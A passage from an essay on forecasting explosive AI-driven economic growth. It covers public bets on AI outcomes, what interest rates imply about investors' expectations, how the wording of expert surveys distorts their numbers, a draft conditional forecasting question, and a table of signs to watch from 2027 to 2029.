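The bettors considered several ways to guarantee payment, but each had problems. Colbourn offered his reputation. He had heard that a contract using his house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable. An escrow agent would have to be trustworthy and would hold the money until the bet settled, so someone who wanted to spend it before the world ended couldn't. Commenters also worried that a person who truly expects doom has little reason to save money for repayment.

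The terms of the bet are weak evidence of how likely Colbourn thought extinction was. A commenter pointed out that he could have borrowed the money more cheaply. The crypto-backed loans open to him cost about 10% a year, at which €10,000 would have grown to a debt of about €14,200, and he wouldn't have had to repay that after an extinction either. Colbourn answered that his main motive was to show publicly how seriously he took the risk. Someone who bets for publicity will accept worse odds than his beliefs justify.

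An explosion changes the value of money less drastically than extinction, but enough to matter. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, a common assumption in economics. If the bettors would be *m* times as rich in a boom, a bet that pays *W* for a stake of *S* is fair at the probability *p* where

*p* × *W*/*m* = (1 − *p*) × *S*.

The four-to-one odds in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* imply a 20% chance if *m* is 1. If everyone involved would be twice as rich after a boom, the break-even probability is 33%. MacAskill's side should then take the bet only if they think the chance of fast growth is above 33%, while Moll's side can take it if they think the chance is anywhere below that. The stakes are adjusted for inflation, so the winners' dollars would buy as much as before, but they would still matter less to people who had become richer. Shares are a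 better unit if their prices rise along with people's incomes.

### The unemployment bet

Grilo did find a taker for a near-term bet, which settles in January 2028. In Grilo (2025), *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, he agrees to donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if the US unemployment rate averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise Manheim donates $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. These stakes imply a one-in-three probability of unemployment that high, the same figure Grilo gave Greenblatt as an upper limit.

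Manheim's bet on unemployment is clear and quick to settle, but its outcome would be weak evidence about AI. He said he bet partly because he expected advanced AI soon and partly because he was pessimistic about American economic policy and the chance of a recession. He would win if a banking crisis pushed unemployment to 9%. Also, explosive growth needn't raise unemployment if the people AI displaces quickly find other work.

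The odds are hard to interpret too. Manheim called the bet close to fair by his own estimate and also a hedge, since the money would be worth more to him if he turned out to be right. That is the formula above with *m* below one, so he could accept these odds while giving high unemployment somewhat less than one in three. Another commenter, Dan Keys, objected that bets teach onlookers more when both sides hold out for terms they consider very profitable. I think he's right about a bet whose main product is a public number, though

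 a bettor who holds out too long ends up with no bet at all.

The comments also contain an offer much closer to the growth dispute. Thomas Kwa wrote that he saw a more than 25% chance of world energy use rising by 25% within a single year at some point before 2035. He cited medians of 30% for AI experts and under 1% for superforecasters, a gap like the one between A and B. Grilo suggested staking $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000. At a probability of 25%, Kwa's expected gain would be zero, and he declined. He added that financial markets would probably offer better odds, for instance through options that pay out if real interest rates become very high.

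### Interest rates as market evidence

A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that real rates should already be high if investors expect advanced AI soon. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or kill them, so lenders become scarce and rates rise. Long-term real rates were low, so either advanced AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

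The textbook version is

real rate = impatience + θ × growth in consumption per person,

where θ measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. With growth at 15%, it is 16%.

Actual rates are far below that. On 23 November 2026, inflation-protected US government bonds paid 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty, according to the German finance page *US-Anleihen* (2026). The first two figures imply that lenders were accepting about 3% a year from late 2031 to late 2036. Lenders confident of explosive growth by 2031 would have demanded several times as much.

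Investors could still have given explosive growth a serious chance. If an explosion means four more years of 2% growth followed by six at 15%, a 10% chance of one raises the ten-year real rate in the textbook model from 3% to only about 3.6%, and a 25% chance raises it to about 4.5%. The actual ten-year rate rose by about one percentage point over the year to November, but that has ordinary explanations. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports inflation of 3.8% and a market expecting the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin argues that interest rates show investors don't confidently expect growth near 30% soon, but concedes that even 5% growth would be hard to detect in them.

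Long-term interest rates have also fallen around AI news, although expectations of explosive growth would be expected to raise them. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

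In the textbook model, that would mean investors responded to good AI news by expecting slower growth or by thinking an extreme outcome less likely. Extinction and unlimited abundance both count as extreme because a bond's payout is worth nothing if nobody is alive or nobody lacks anything. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations compatible with faster growth. For example, AI might enrich shareholders at the expense of people who buy safe bonds, or make government debt safer.

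Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, asked whether AI explains why estimates of the long-run real rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in these estimates over the three days around each AI release and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. So AI news doesn't seem to explain the rise, though they warn that the sample is short.

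Theory doesn't settle which way interest rates would move either. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model has growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. But *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes a model in which competition to own future AI labour pushes rates up before any breakthrough. Low real rates are therefore only modest evidence against an explosion by 2031. Kwa's options also call for caution, because they could expire worthless during a boom if rates stay low.

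### How wording changes what a number means

A small change in wording can make the numbers from expert surveys unusable as odds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and at first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. It had actually asked what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that "rapid" was the best match. After criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

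An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of the panel she expects to say "rapid". Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel would say "rapid" if it happened and 15% would say so if it didn't. The share she should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%. Another expert might also answer 30% because he thinks 30% of the panel will say "rapid" whatever happens, so we can't infer from the answer alone how likely either expert thinks rapid progress is.

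Under the "best match" rule, a world with less progress than the slow scenario describes still counts as slow, so a voter can choose "slow" without expecting everything in that scenario. Critics thought the slow scenario was itself ambitious, and that presenting it as the minimum could push answers upwards.

The format of the answer matters most when probabilities are small. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. B's overall figure of 0.6% is small enough that the format could affect it, so it is worth asking him for it both ways.

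A question that an arbiter settles has the same weakness as the panel question, because forecasters have to predict the arbiter's ruling. A forecaster who gives automation before 2029 a 5% chance, and expects the arbiter to be wrong one time in ten, should put the chance of a "yes" ruling at 14% and expect about two-thirds of those rulings to be mistakes. Even if she thinks real automation would bring explosive growth 40% of the time, she should put the chance of explosive growth after a "yes" ruling at only about 14%. Forecasters should state how often they expect the arbiter to be wrong, because those who seem to disagree about economics may only differ in how much they trust the arbiter.

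### A draft question

The draft below uses the criteria for automation and growth worked out earlier, in shortened form.

> **If AI does more than 99% of software engineering before 2029, will gross world product grow by at least 15% in any calendar year before 2031?** By 30 June 2029, an arbiter named in advance by both sides of the bet decides whether AI more likely than not did more than 99% of software engineering in the last three months of 2028. "Software engineering" means the work that a typical senior engineer who managed nobody and needed no vision for the job did in 2025. The automated share is one minus the ratio of the human hours the work takes, including instructions, review and repairs, to the hours it took in 2025. AI must do the work as well and as cheaply as the engineer did. The question is void if the arbiter decides that AI did not pass 99%, or reaches no decision by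 30 September 2029. The answer is yes if gross world product, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15% higher in any year from 2027 to 2030 than in the highest earlier year. To measure this, both sides chain the IMF's world growth rates, weighted by purchasing power. They take each year's rate from the following year's October *World Economic Outlook* and ignore later revisions. If that edition has not appeared by 31 December, they use the World Bank's series at constant prices and fixed exchange rates. If a new way of measuring AI decides the result, or neither source has a figure for 2030 by 31 December 2031, the arbiter estimates growth under the old method. The yes side puts in $2,000 and the no side $8,000, an implied probability of 20%. An escrow agent holds both stakes in one fund of world shares. The winner takes the whole fund, but if the question is void, each side takes back its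 original proportion. If a bettor dies, the estate takes over the bet.

The arbiter has to rule on automation before the IMF publishes its October 2029 figures, so that a boom, or the lack of one, can't influence the ruling. The $10,000 total keeps the no side's stake within the maximum Grilo has offered to bet. Anyone who only wants a forecast can delete the last paragraph.

### Signs to watch from 2027 to 2029

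A sign should move a forecast according to how much more likely it is in a world heading for an explosion than in one that isn't. Suppose a sign would appear in 80% of worlds heading for an explosion and 16% of the others. If it appears, the odds of an explosion rise fivefold, which takes A's conditional figure from 40% to 77% and B's from 2% to 9%. If it doesn't appear, A's falls to 14% and B's to 0.5%. A and B should agree on how likely the sign is in each kind of world before the date arrives, because afterwards each will be tempted to say he expected the result.

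The signs overlap, so multiplying the odds separately for each one would count some of the same evidence twice. The thresholds in the table are judgements, mostly based on extending the trends and scenarios discussed earlier. "Conditional" means the chance of an explosion if AI passes 99% before 2029, and "overall" means the chance of one before 2031.

| Date | Sign | If it appears | If it doesn't |
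|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | OpenAI's agents finish about 65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, up from 35% in October 2026, on a similar mix of tasks | Automation up | Automation down, sharply if the rate is below 50% |
| End of 2027 | Outside tests on ordinary engineering jobs, counting all human hours, put the automated share above 90% | Automation up sharply, since the step to 99% might take about a year | Automation down, and the third question will probably be void |
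| January 2028 | US unemployment averaged more than 8% in 2027 | Overall up slightly if output grew fast; no change if output fell | Almost no change |
| Early 2028 | Algorithmic efficiency doubles faster each time, without faster growth in research computing | Conditional up | Conditional down a little |
| Mid-2028 | People use AI for about 8% of all US work, up from 1.4% in mid-2026, as Anthropic's extreme scenario would require | Conditional and overall up | Both down, sharply if the share is below 4% |
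| End of 2028 | AI can do most other computer-based work as well and as cheaply as people | Conditional up sharply, though software engineering would deserve less of the credit | Conditional down sharply, even if AI has mastered engineering |
| End of 2028 | US investment is above 30% of GDP, compared with a normal 20% or so | Overall up | Overall down, because the extra computers and buildings won't exist in time |
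| June 2029 | The arbiter rules that AI passed 99% before 2029 | Overall moves to the conditional figure | Overall falls to the figure for no automation, which is 1% for A |
| October 2029 | The IMF expects world growth above 5% for 2029 | Overall up sharply | Overall close to zero if growth is still about 3% |
| Any time | Real interest rates for the years after 2031 pass 6% without a surge in inflation or government borrowing | Overall up moderately | Little change |
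| Any time | All the leading AI companies stop training new models for six months or more | Automation and overall down | No change |
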